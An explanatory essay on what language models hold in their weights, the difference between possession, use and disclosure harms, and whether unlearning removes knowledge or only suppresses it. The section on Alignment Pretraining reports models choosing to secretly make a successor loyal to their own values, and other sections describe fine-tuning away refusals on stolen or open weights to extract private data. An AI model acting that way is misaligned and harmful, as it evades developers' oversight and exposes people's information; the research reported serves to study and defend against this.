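# Which harms come from an AI model holding knowledge, and which from disclosing it

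## What does it mean for a model to hold knowledge, and to disclose it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and the weights end up holding much of what that text contained. Most of this is grammar and common facts, but some is copyrighted prose, private people's details, or technical material that could help somebody make a weapon. A model can hold such information without ever stating it.

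A possession harm exists because a model holds information, even if the information never comes out and nobody acts on it. A disclosure harm arises only when the information reaches someone. A use harm arises when the model or its operator acts on the information without revealing it, as when a lender's system turns down an applicant because of an illness and prints only "declined". Blocking an answer can prevent a disclosure harm, but it doesn't prevent a possession harm or a use harm like the applicant's.

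Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing between holding knowledge and disclosing it comes from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers. It distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Understanding why these differ requires a rough idea of how information gets into the weights.

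### How training puts information into the weights

Developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable after that sequence. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a trained model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon".

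Cooper and colleagues use the invented sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567." Suppose that several hundred web pages carry it, each copied from another. Each time the model trains on one of the copies, its weights shift slightly to make "555" more likely after "Susan's phone number is", and "123" more likely after that. After enough repetitions, Susan's number becomes by far the most likely continuation. Many of the weights that now favour "555" also help predict recipes and court judgments, and training never writes the number into a slot labelled "Susan".

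Once training ends, the weights define a fixed set of probabilities. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, uses them to pick the tokens. One rule always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Others draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so answers vary from run to run although the model has not changed.

With an ordinary computer file, as Lemley and Cooper put it, one can point to a particular set of 1s and 0s and say that these are the file, but one generally cannot do this for information in a model. Even the people who build models typically do not know which pieces of information a model retains, or where.

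Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* whether a model keeps a single entry for each fact, as a good database would. They tested several models on simple facts, such as the capital of France, using open questions, blanks to fill, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements. For each pairing of a fact with a format, they searched for a small set of internal components whose deactivation would disrupt that pairing and little else, and they found such sets. In one representative test, on countries' official languages, switching off a set cut accuracy on the targeted format by 29 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent.

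The formats were only partly separate, and some overlapped more than others. Still, this means that even a successful search finds one route to a fact rather than the fact itself. If a developer disables the route from "What is Susan's number?", the model may still complete "You can call Susan on ..." with the number. Elhelo and colleagues give the same warning about attempts to edit or delete knowledge.

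Long passages are even harder to locate. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), summarising earlier work, describes a memorised paragraph as depending on many separate triggers that are entangled with the model's general language ability, whereas a single fact may have a more definite location. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied the Pythia family of research models and found influences on memorised text in every part of the model, with distinct peaks in some regions. The memorised examples were most sensitive to change in the lower layers, which other training data constantly eroded. That would explain why repetition matters so much, since each new copy of Susan's sentence would restore what the intervening text had eroded.

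### Verbatim text, facts and conclusions

"Knowledge" covers several things that a model can do, and a measure that deals with one may miss another.

A model has memorised training text when its weights store the text in a form that allows exact or near-exact reproduction. The model then assigns one sequence such a high probability that almost every alternative is very unlikely. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorised text. Memorisation is very uneven. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book when prompted with a short snippet from its opening. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, though Meta had trained on that book too. A failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent from the weights, since another prompt or decoding rule might have worked.

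Knowing a fact is different from reciting the sentence that taught it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference by putting each question to a model eight times. The model's score on a question is the share of correct answers among those that a grader could mark right or wrong. The paper says a model "encodes" a fact if it scores above one half on *at least one* task that supplies the original context, such as the Wikipedia text up to the missing name. The model "knows" the fact only if it scores above one half on *every* one of four questions, which vary in wording and direction. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first concert but fail when asked which band played its first concert at that club.

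GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without intermediate reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. This gap between holding and stating facts arose without anyone trying to hide anything. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the rates may not carry over to obscure material.

A model can also yield conclusions that no training document contains. Cooper and colleagues use *observed information* for what the developer explicitly presents to the model during training, and *latent information* for what can be derived from the patterns the model has learned. Susan's number is observed. Suppose the training data also mention that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and elsewhere that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The conclusion that Carlos will be in Philadelphia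 on Thursday is latent. No document states it, and it may be false if, for example, Carlos attends by video. What the group calls higher-order concepts, such as a grasp of chemistry, are at the far end of the same scale, and a model assembles them from too many sources to survey.

### Removal and suppression

Removal means making the weights the same, or nearly the same, as if the model had never learned the information. The direct way is to delete the relevant documents and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", though it is often prohibitively expensive for large models. Cooper and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because retraining directly targets only observed information, so the unwanted information may still be latent in the new model or appear in its outputs. Deleting documents doesn't prevent a model from inferring information that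 the remaining data does not contain. Data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it directly, has the same limitation but avoids training twice.

Suppression is any measure that stops information from appearing in outputs and leaves open whether the weights still hold it.

Suppressing a model's outputs and deleting its training data cannot substitute for each other. A suppressed phone number may still be in the weights. Deleting every page with Susan's number does not make the number impossible to generate, since a model that has learned what telephone numbers look like can produce hers by chance. The deletion may also be incomplete if a page lists the number under her married name. With a concept, any boundary around what to delete is arbitrary. The group's example is Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs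 of people in costume, while deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far more than anyone wanted.

### Where suppression can act

An operator can intervene at several points between a user's question and the reply. Two of these points involve fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a small additional dataset.

| Point of action | What the operator does | What this leaves in the weights |
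|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Screens prompts and stops a request for Susan's number before the model receives it | Everything: the weights do not change |
| System prompt | Adds a standing instruction, such as "never give out private telephone numbers", to every user's prompt | Everything: the weights do not change |
| Training to refuse | Fine-tunes the model to decline, or to reply "I don't know" | Altered weights, but the change targets the habit of answering and may leave the number intact |
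| Unlearning aimed at outputs | Fine-tunes the model until the number becomes an unlikely continuation, or scrambles the internal activity that the question sets off | Altered weights; only testing can show how much of the number survives |
| Output filter | Checks the finished reply and withholds it if it contains the number | Everything: the weights do not change |

A filter needs Susan's number, or some equivalent of it, to detect the number in a reply. Cooper and colleagues point out that suppression may therefore require an operator to keep the information being suppressed, so a provider could remove the number from its model and still possess it in the surrounding system. This hardly matters if the harm comes from disclosing the number, but it may defeat the purpose if the harm comes from possessing it.

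Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *SoK* and sort twenty kinds of technique by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or accept suppressing it. They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, since data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while keeping harmful knowledge from users may require only control of the output. However, a technique intended to remove knowledge may fail to do so, and asking the model is not enough to find out what it still holds.

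### Looking past the answers

Elicitation is any attempt to make a model show knowledge or ability that it does not show by default, including by rewording a question or fine-tuning the model. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models on factual questions with no feedback except whether each answer was right, then tested them on separate facts. One Llama model's accuracy on a set of real search queries rose from 30 to 46 per cent. The training had not supplied the tested facts, so the model most likely held them already. Indeed, the original model could usually reach the same answers when given 256 attempts at each question. On a much harder set of questions, which the models had rarely answered correctly before, the training made almost no difference.

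Probing means reading information from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply, instead of from its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured knowledge as the fraction of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. Across three open models, the classifier's score was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best score they could compute from the models' output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for a Llama model to 57 per cent for one of Google's Gemma models. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A probe of this design ranks candidates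 that somebody else supplies, so it could confirm a guess at Susan's number more readily than it could produce the number.

A model can retain much of what it learned about a fact it appears to have forgotten. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned new facts one after another and stopped giving some of the earlier ones in its answers. Learning a fact had raised its log-probability, which measures how likely the model finds a sentence. Where the training had consisted of repeated statements, the lost facts kept about 69 per cent of that gain. None of these experiments involved deliberate suppression, but they show that a model's failure to state a fact is poor evidence that it doesn't hold it.

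### Who can reach the weights

How much of this matters in practice depends on access. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, and the provider keeps the weights. They can vary their questions, but they see only the replies, and any filters the provider uses sit between them and the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever has the weights can choose the decoding procedure, probe and fine-tune the model at will, and write the system prompt or leave it out. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can do the same. Cooper and colleagues note that open-weight models cannot include system-level safeguards by themselves, so whoever builds a product on one has to add them.

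Susan's number can pass through both situations. Suppose she complains, and the provider fine-tunes its hosted model to decline requests for her number and adds an output filter. Users who ask for the number are now refused, but the weights may still make 555-123-4567 the most likely continuation of "Susan's phone number is". A year later the provider publishes the weights, or an employee steals them. The filter runs on the provider's servers, so it doesn't come with the weights. The new holder fine-tunes the model on unrelated questions until it stops refusing, then types "Susan's phone number is". The model completes the sentence with her number, without having been trained on it again.

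### The quarrel over the word "unlearning"

Researchers have used "unlearning" for nearly everything in the table above. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that they overuse it. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for a single guarantee. Let *D* be the training data and *F* a precisely specified part of it, the forget set. A procedure unlearns *F* if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on *D* without *F*:

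distance(unlearned model, model retrained on *D* without *F*) ≤ *τ*

Here *τ* is a tolerance stated in advance, and the distance may be measured in weights or in behaviour. Refusals, filters and edits to particular facts serve a different purpose, and Yoon and colleagues want them to be called something else.

Specialists disagree about whether to classify gradient ascent as removing knowledge or suppressing outputs. The method runs ordinary training in reverse on the text to be forgotten, which makes that text less probable. Ren and colleagues class it among methods intended to remove knowledge, though they doubt that it succeeds. Yoon and colleagues class it as output suppression. The classification also affects what counts as success. If a test rewards a model just for failing to give the reference answer, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even where a model that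 had never seen the text would have answered partly right.

The section "Isn't It Enough to Not Answer?" accepts that reliably withholding information is often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs, as in the many deployments where users should not be able to obtain private data, copyrighted excerpts or unsafe instructions. It argues that withholding is not sufficient when an application requires the influence of the data to be gone, or the forgetting to survive later changes to the model. The paper cites experiments in which paraphrases or a little further training brought supposedly forgotten content back.

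Their other reason concerns what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that a rival's model generated, then makes its own model refuse every problem in that collection. The refusals hide the solutions, but training on the solutions may still have made the model better at mathematics in general, and a test limited to the original problems would not detect that improvement.

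The reply is convincing where outsiders can alter the weights, and where the grievance is about the training itself. It is less convincing if Susan only wants strangers to stop phoning her. A model retrained without the pages she listed would satisfy the strict definition, but it might still give out her number from a page nobody had listed. The paper accepts that a retrained model may properly answer from whatever data remain, and treats a demand that it stay silent regardless as a matter of policy. The guarantee it defends is therefore stronger against possession harms, but a well-maintained filter would work better against some disclosure harms.

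As a compromise, they also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that each use comes with an explicit guarantee and a baseline to test it against. In that broad sense, unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Whether the change removes the knowledge or only suppresses it has to be tested.

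## Can information do harm if it is never disclosed?

Suppose that Susan's telephone number could never leave the model. No prompt makes the model reveal it, nobody steals the weights, and nobody reads the number from the model's internal activations. The model otherwise runs as before. Any harm that disappears under this assumption, such as strangers phoning Susan after getting her number from the model, is a disclosure harm.

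The harm that remains comes from possession or from use. To tell which, suppose that the provider also switches the model off and keeps the weights on a disk in a locked room. If the harm stops, it came from use, and if it continues, it comes from possession. For example, the lender's system that rejected the sick applicant rejects no one once the lender switches it off, so that harm came from use.

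To keep information secret, a system must avoid revealing it through its decisions as well as its statements. If a clerk knows that a lending system refuses people with good credit records only on health grounds, the clerk can infer that a refused applicant with a good record is ill. The refusal then harms her twice, since she loses the loan and the clerk learns of her illness.

Possessing information often seems harmful only because it creates a risk of some other harm. A spare key under a doormat does no harm until a burglar finds it. Similarly, a secret in a model's weights may be dangerous only because it could get out. That danger belongs under disclosure, since it would disappear if the secret could never get out. Real safeguards are imperfect, so the danger still matters, but listing it under possession as well would count it twice.

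Harm from fear of disclosure is harder to classify. Susan may change her phone number and spend an afternoon telling her friends, even though the model never discloses the old one. However, she loses the afternoon because of her *belief* that the model holds her number. She would have lost it even if she had been mistaken, and deleting the number without telling her would not have prevented the loss.

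### Trade secrets, terrorist manuals and dangerous truths

Under Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), acquiring, using and disclosing a trade secret without its holder's consent can each be unlawful. Suppose a firm copies a rival's varnish formula from a server it has no right to access. The copying is unlawful acquisition even if the firm never uses or shares the formula. Making varnish with the formula is unlawful use, even if customers can't work out the formula from the product. Publishing it is unlawful disclosure. A shop that sells the varnish also commits unlawful use if it knew, or should have known, where the formula came from.

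The varnish is a clear case of use harm, since the rival loses customers even though the formula never leaves the firm's factory. The copy in the safe is less clear. Article 4 forbids taking the secret, which is different from having it. An employee who learns the formula under a confidentiality agreement holds the same information lawfully, and does wrong only by disclosing it or by using it in breach of a duty. The objection to the copy in the safe is therefore to how it got there. For a model, the taking corresponds to collecting the data and training on it, and deleting the formula from the weights afterwards would end the possession without undoing the taking.

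Section 58 of the United Kingdom's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is fifteen years. The offence doesn't require the accused to have passed the information on or planned an attack.

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers information because of what a terrorist could do with it. A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the section names journalism and academic research as examples, so a historian might lawfully keep the same bomb manual that a bomb-maker could be convicted for having. Parliament seems to have made possession an offence because of what it may lead to. That can be sensible where the authorities might not catch the later act in time, and it may be the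 right policy for weapons-related knowledge in a model, but it doesn't make possession a harm in itself.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the dissemination, or potential dissemination, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Many of the examples it catalogues are disclosure harms, such as the spread of a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence. In others, information can do harm even if the person who receives it never passes it on. Drug trials keep researchers from knowing which patients received the drug because that knowledge could bias their judgement. People who spend time with bad role models can come to resemble them without meaning to.

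Bostrom's "knowing-too-much hazard" comes closer to a harm of pure possession. When Stalin's wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who declined to sign the false certificate were later sentenced to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. Holding valuable information can similarly make a model's provider a target for thieves. In both cases, though, the danger comes from how other people respond to the possession, and the provider's loss is separate from any loss to the people whose information it holds.

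### Does Susan lose privacy before anyone looks?

Holding personal information is the most serious candidate for a harm that comes from possession alone. On *control accounts* of privacy, a person loses privacy once she loses control over information about herself. On *access accounts*, she loses it only when somebody actually obtains the information. The dispute became more pressing in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting internet and telephone records in bulk. On the control account, the agencies invaded the privacy of whole populations, but on the access account they invaded only the privacy of people whose records an analyst looked at.

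*Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (Macnish, 2018) defends the access account with a story about a diary. A man leaves his diary in a coffee shop and comes back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She says she picked it up to keep it safe and has not opened it. Macnish argues that the man lost no privacy, even though he had no control over the diary for thirty minutes.

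Macnish then varies the story. In one version, the stranger reads the diary out of curiosity and does nothing with what she learns. In another, she reads it and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. In a third, she makes the same demand without reading it, because she can see from the owner's face that it contains something damaging. Macnish thinks the owner loses privacy only in the versions where she reads the diary. But he judges the owner to be worse off when she blackmails him over the unread diary than when she reads it out of curiosity, because the blackmail takes away his security.

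The access account therefore doesn't make it harmless to seize control of information. An owner who keeps his diary decides what happens to it and bears the consequences, good and bad. If a stranger takes it, she makes the decisions and gets the benefits, while he still suffers any harm. Macnish argues that this gives the new holder an incentive to take risks that fall on the owner, and gives the owner a good reason to feel vulnerable. A model's provider is in a similar position with Susan's number. It chooses how much to spend on safeguards and earns the revenue, but Susan gets the calls if the number is disclosed. On the never-leaves-the-model test, most of this is a risk of disclosure and the fear that the risk produces.

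In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021) describe a case in which Smith secretly taps the telephone of his neighbour Jones, who is away for several months and makes no calls. They think Smith clearly violates Jones's right to privacy, even though he hears nothing. If so, someone can violate a person's right to privacy without accessing any information about them.

On the control account, it is still unclear why the diary's owner suffers no violation. The same problem arises in an older case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a neighbour invents an X-ray device that can see through walls but has not yet pointed it at anyone's house. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accept that neither case involves a violation, so they narrow the relevant kind of control. A person has *negative control* over information if she can stop someone who attempts to obtain it. The householder still has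 negative control because the inventor could look but hasn't tried, whereas Jones lacks it because Smith has tried and Jones can't stop him. On their revised account, a violation occurs if and only if someone involuntarily loses negative control over access to personal information through another agent's actions, for which that agent is responsible. The diary case doesn't qualify because the owner left the diary behind himself and the stranger never tried to read it.

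A defender of the access account can reply that the wiretap was wrong but failed to violate Jones's privacy. Macnish says the same of a spy who points a laser microphone at a couple's window but hears nothing because they are playing music towards the glass. In his view, the spy has done wrong, not least by deliberately attempting to violate their privacy, but the attempt failed. Similarly, if Smith removes the device before Jones comes home and Jones never learns of it, Smith has certainly wronged him, but it is much harder to say how Jones's life has gone worse.

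Whether being wronged is itself a harm matters more for sorting harms than the definition of privacy does. If it is, possessing information can harm people even if it never affects them in any other way. If a harm must set back someone's life or interests, the tap on the unused telephone harms no one. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt claim only that their case gives a reason to prefer the control account, which other reasons may outweigh. They don't need to settle whether every violation is also a harm, but anyone counting the harms of possession does.

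Even on the control account, Susan has a fairly weak complaint against the developer. Her number was already on several hundred public web pages, so copying them took little control away from her. Patients would have a much stronger complaint against a clinic that trained a model on their letters without asking. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt hold that bulk storage by an intelligence agency violates privacy even if no employee ever looks at the records. That verdict fits their definition only if collecting the records counts as an attempt to obtain the information in them. A developer who gathers billions of pages to teach a model English may not be attempting to find out anything about Susan. Data-protection law has its own rules about storage, which don't depend on how philosophers settle this question.

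### Does the model count as someone who looks?

The access account would give a different answer if the model's own processing counted as access. Macnish's 2018 paper assumed that access means access by a human, but left open whether access by a machine counts. He noted that if automated searches count, the intelligence agencies violated privacy with every record their software scanned.

Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, argues that machines can diminish privacy without any human involvement. He treats privacy as a relation in which one party loses privacy when another gains knowledge of her. Robots and AI systems, he says, can form reliable beliefs about people without being conscious, and can act on those beliefs in ways that affect people's opportunities. He leaves open when diminishing privacy is wrong or harmful.

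The opposing view is that access requires understanding what the information means. A camera captures images of a bedroom, but on this view the people in the room lose no privacy to the camera alone. Likewise, a system without understanding cannot diminish privacy, though its owners may do a great deal of damage with it. Some philosophers avoid the question of machine understanding by treating a tool and its users as one extended agent, so that when an agency's software reads an email, the agency has read it.

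Kerr's argument and the extended-agent argument both apply better to some things a model does than to others. If a model answers a question about bread while its weights hold Susan's number, it forms no belief about Susan in any useful sense, and its provider learns nothing about her. A lender's model that rates an applicant as less reliable because it associates her name with an illness is behaving much more like a prying loan officer. The case for treating a model as an observer is therefore strongest when the model also acts on the information, and in that situation the applicant can object to how the information was used, whether or not anyone calls it a loss of privacy.

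### Harm from silent use

Suppose the lender's applicant once wrote about her multiple sclerosis on a public forum under her own name, and the model trained on the post. Her application doesn't mention the illness, but the model still gives her a lower score than it would give someone with an identical application who hadn't written such a post. The lender's software then declines her application because of the score. An output filter that searches for medical information finds none in the model's reply and lets it through. An instruction never to mention an applicant's health doesn't help either, because the model can lower her score without mentioning it.

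The lender could test for this by resubmitting the application under an unfamiliar name. If the score rises, the model was using something it associates with her real name. Finding out what that was might take many trials. Removing the forum post from the training data might not be enough, because the model could still infer the illness from regular payments to a specialist clinic. A remedy for use harm may therefore have to constrain the decision itself, for example by requiring that scores stay the same when health-related details change.

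Leaked test answers do harm in a different way, by inflating a model's score. Suppose a developer tests a model's medical knowledge with 1,000 questions, 200 of which appeared in the training data with their answers. The model gets all 200 right from memory. It gets 60 per cent of the other 800 right, which is its real level of ability. Its overall score is (200 + 480) ÷ 1,000, or 68 per cent. A hospital that requires 65 per cent then buys the model, even though its real ability is below that threshold.

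The model gave the answers only to examiners who already had them, so nobody learned a secret. The harm came from the model's use of the memorised answers and from the hospital's trust in the result. The case resembles Bostrom's example of a researcher who knows which patients received the drug. Blocking the memorised answers would not repair the score, since the model would then fail questions that it might have answered properly if it had never seen the answers. The examiners need either new questions or a model that never saw the old ones.

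### Can stories about bad machines make a model behave badly?

Information in the training data may also change how a model behaves in general. The internet contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on them might learn to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then do so itself when told that it is one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

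Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version trained on ordinary data. For a second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 per cent of the main training data. Two more versions trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which misbehaved in one set of documents and behaved well in the other. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data in each case.

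The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the model's own values. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered.

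| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories of bad behaviour raised the misaligned share only from 45 to 51 per cent on the scenarios they covered, and did not raise it at all on the others. Both figures are close to the 50 per cent that a model picking actions at random would score. Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the result can't show that the bad examples alone were responsible.

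After further training as an assistant, however, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The increase in misaligned choices did persist in some other versions, which were given such stories only late in the original training. The benefit of good examples also lasted. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary data.

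The experiment used small models answering single questions with two options, and training cost too much for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance. Choosing an answer is also different from acting in the world. The experiment still gives good evidence that what a model reads about AI can affect its choices without the model repeating any of it, but much weaker evidence that knowledge of misbehaviour is dangerous to hold. Stopping the model from repeating the stories would not address the effect, and removing them from its training worked less well than adding better ones.

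### Adding up the harms

For one piece of information held in one model over a fixed period, such as a year, the harms combine as follows:

expected harm = harm of holding + *P*(use) × harm of use + *P*(disclosure) × harm of disclosure

*P*(use) is the probability that the model or its operator acts on the information in a way that affects someone, and *P*(disclosure) is the probability that the information reaches someone who should not have it. The harm of holding is not multiplied by a probability, because the model already holds the information. The other two terms cover any risk that holding it will lead to something worse.

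In this example, the information is the applicant's illness, and all the numbers are invented. The harm to her is 100 units if her employer finds out, 40 if she is unfairly refused credit, and 1 from the model holding the information at all. In a hosted model with no safeguards, the chance of use is 5 per cent and the chance of disclosure is 20 per cent. In an open-weight model, these rise to 10 and 50 per cent because many more people can run it for their own purposes and look for what it contains. Suppression consists of refusal training and an output filter for the hosted model, but only refusal training for the open-weight model.

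| Model (invented numbers) | Holding | Use | Disclosure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no suppression | 1 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 23 |
| Hosted, with suppression | 1 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 4 |
| Open-weight, no suppression | 1 | 0.10 × 40 = 4 | 0.50 × 100 = 50 | 55 |
| Open-weight, with suppression | 1 | 0.10 × 40 = 4 | 0.40 × 100 = 40 | 45 |

Suppression reduces only the harm from disclosure. In the hosted model, disclosure accounted for nearly all of the harm, so the total falls by 83 per cent. In the open-weight model, the total falls by 18 per cent, because anyone determined to find the information can train the refusals away. Someone who accepts the access account and thinks that a model's processing is not access would set the harm of holding to zero. That lowers every total by one unit, which matters only where suppression has already removed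 most of the other harm.

The hosted model's remaining 1 per cent chance of disclosure has to include the chance that the weights leak. Suppose the chance of theft during the year is 2 per cent, and a stolen copy discloses the illness with the same 40 per cent probability as the open-weight model. Theft then contributes 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points. This is most of the remaining risk, and better filtering would not prevent the theft.

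The balance is very different for other information. With leaked test answers, the examiners already know anything the model might disclose to them, but the model will almost certainly use the answers whenever they run the test. Suppression therefore prevents almost no harm. With information that could help someone kill thousands of people, disclosure would do so much harm that even a very small probability of it can account for most of the expected harm.

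How likely the information is to be used also depends on who controls the model, which can change. Bostrom points out that citizens may trust the government that builds a database and still fear what a later government will do with it. Similarly, an insurer could buy a hospital and gain control of its model without any record leaving the system.

The terms can also affect each other. Suppose the lender's model previously explained its refusals, and the new filter deletes any sentence about health. The applicant no longer learns why she was turned down, so she can't challenge the decision, and the harm of an unfair refusal rises from 40 units to 60. This raises the use term in the hosted model from 2 to 3.

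## Does unlearning delete knowledge or only stop the model from stating it?

Suppose a developer runs an unlearning method on Susan's number and the model stops giving it. The number may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there even though the model no longer states it. Someone who has the weights can check which happened by training the model a little further, rounding its weights, or reading and altering its internal activations. If the number comes back without anyone supplying it, the weights still held it. Researchers have run such tests on the main unlearning methods since 2023 and have usually recovered much of the supposedly deleted knowledge.

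### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning the model on the forgotten facts would probably let it state them again, but this wouldn't show that it had kept them, because the same fine-tuning would teach them to a model that had never seen them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem.

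They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and the training data said so. If unlearning really removes the fact, the unlearned weights should be the same in both worlds, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the weights after training, and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal then requires

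*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means that nobody could learn anything about the founding year by examining the unlearned weights, whatever technique they used. The definition suits only facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model with a rough sense of history can rule out 1748 without having memorised anything about the organisation.

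Deeb and Roger estimate this quantity with an experiment in four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about each other, and split them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*.
2. Run the unlearning method on both groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on *T* alone.
4. Test it on *V*.

The third step retrains the model on the *T* facts, then tests it only on the *V* facts. The retraining can't teach the *V* facts, because learning when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help anyone date an unrelated earthquake. But it can undo a general tendency to withhold facts, since the same unlearning procedure acted on both groups. In Susan's case, the researcher would train the model on other people's forgotten numbers and then ask for hers. If the model gave it, the number must have come from the weights.

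In an invented example, there are 500 events, and each question offers four possible years. The researcher puts 400 events in *T* and the other 100 in *V*.

| Model (invented figures) | Correct answers on the 100 *V* questions |
|---|---|
| Original model, after training on *T* | 90 |
| Unlearned model | 30 |
| Unlearned model, after training on *T* | 81 |
| Model that never saw any of the events, after training on *T* | 27 |

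Deeb and Roger's *recovery rate* divides the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after training on *T* by the original model's accuracy after the same training. Here it is 81 ÷ 90, or 90 per cent. The last row is a check on the split between *T* and *V*. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers, so 27 suggests that training on *T* taught almost nothing about *V*. A score of 60 would have meant that the two groups shared information, and the 81 would then be much weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning.

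Even after perfect removal, the recovery rate would be above zero because the model can get some answers right by guessing. Guessing alone would score 27 out of 90, or 30 per cent. If we count only the answers above that level, training on *T* brought back 54 of the 63 that unlearning should have removed, or 86 per cent.

### How much came back

For the real experiment, Deeb and Roger mainly used Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. They tested three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from many subjects, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed WMDP questions that relied on the same information as others. Each set had 628 questions in *T* and 157 in *V*.

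They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on text the model should forget with ordinary training on text it should retain. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activations on targeted prompts. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The unlearning used ordinary prose, while the later training and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method that blocked the knowledge in only one format would not look successful.

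All three methods had recovery rates of at least 88 per cent on these facts, in settings where unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. With two runs of 157 questions each, a measured accuracy could be off by about 5.5 percentage points, which is too little to change the conclusion.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods had failed because they were applied too weakly, to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25 per cent, the forgotten years could still be recovered.

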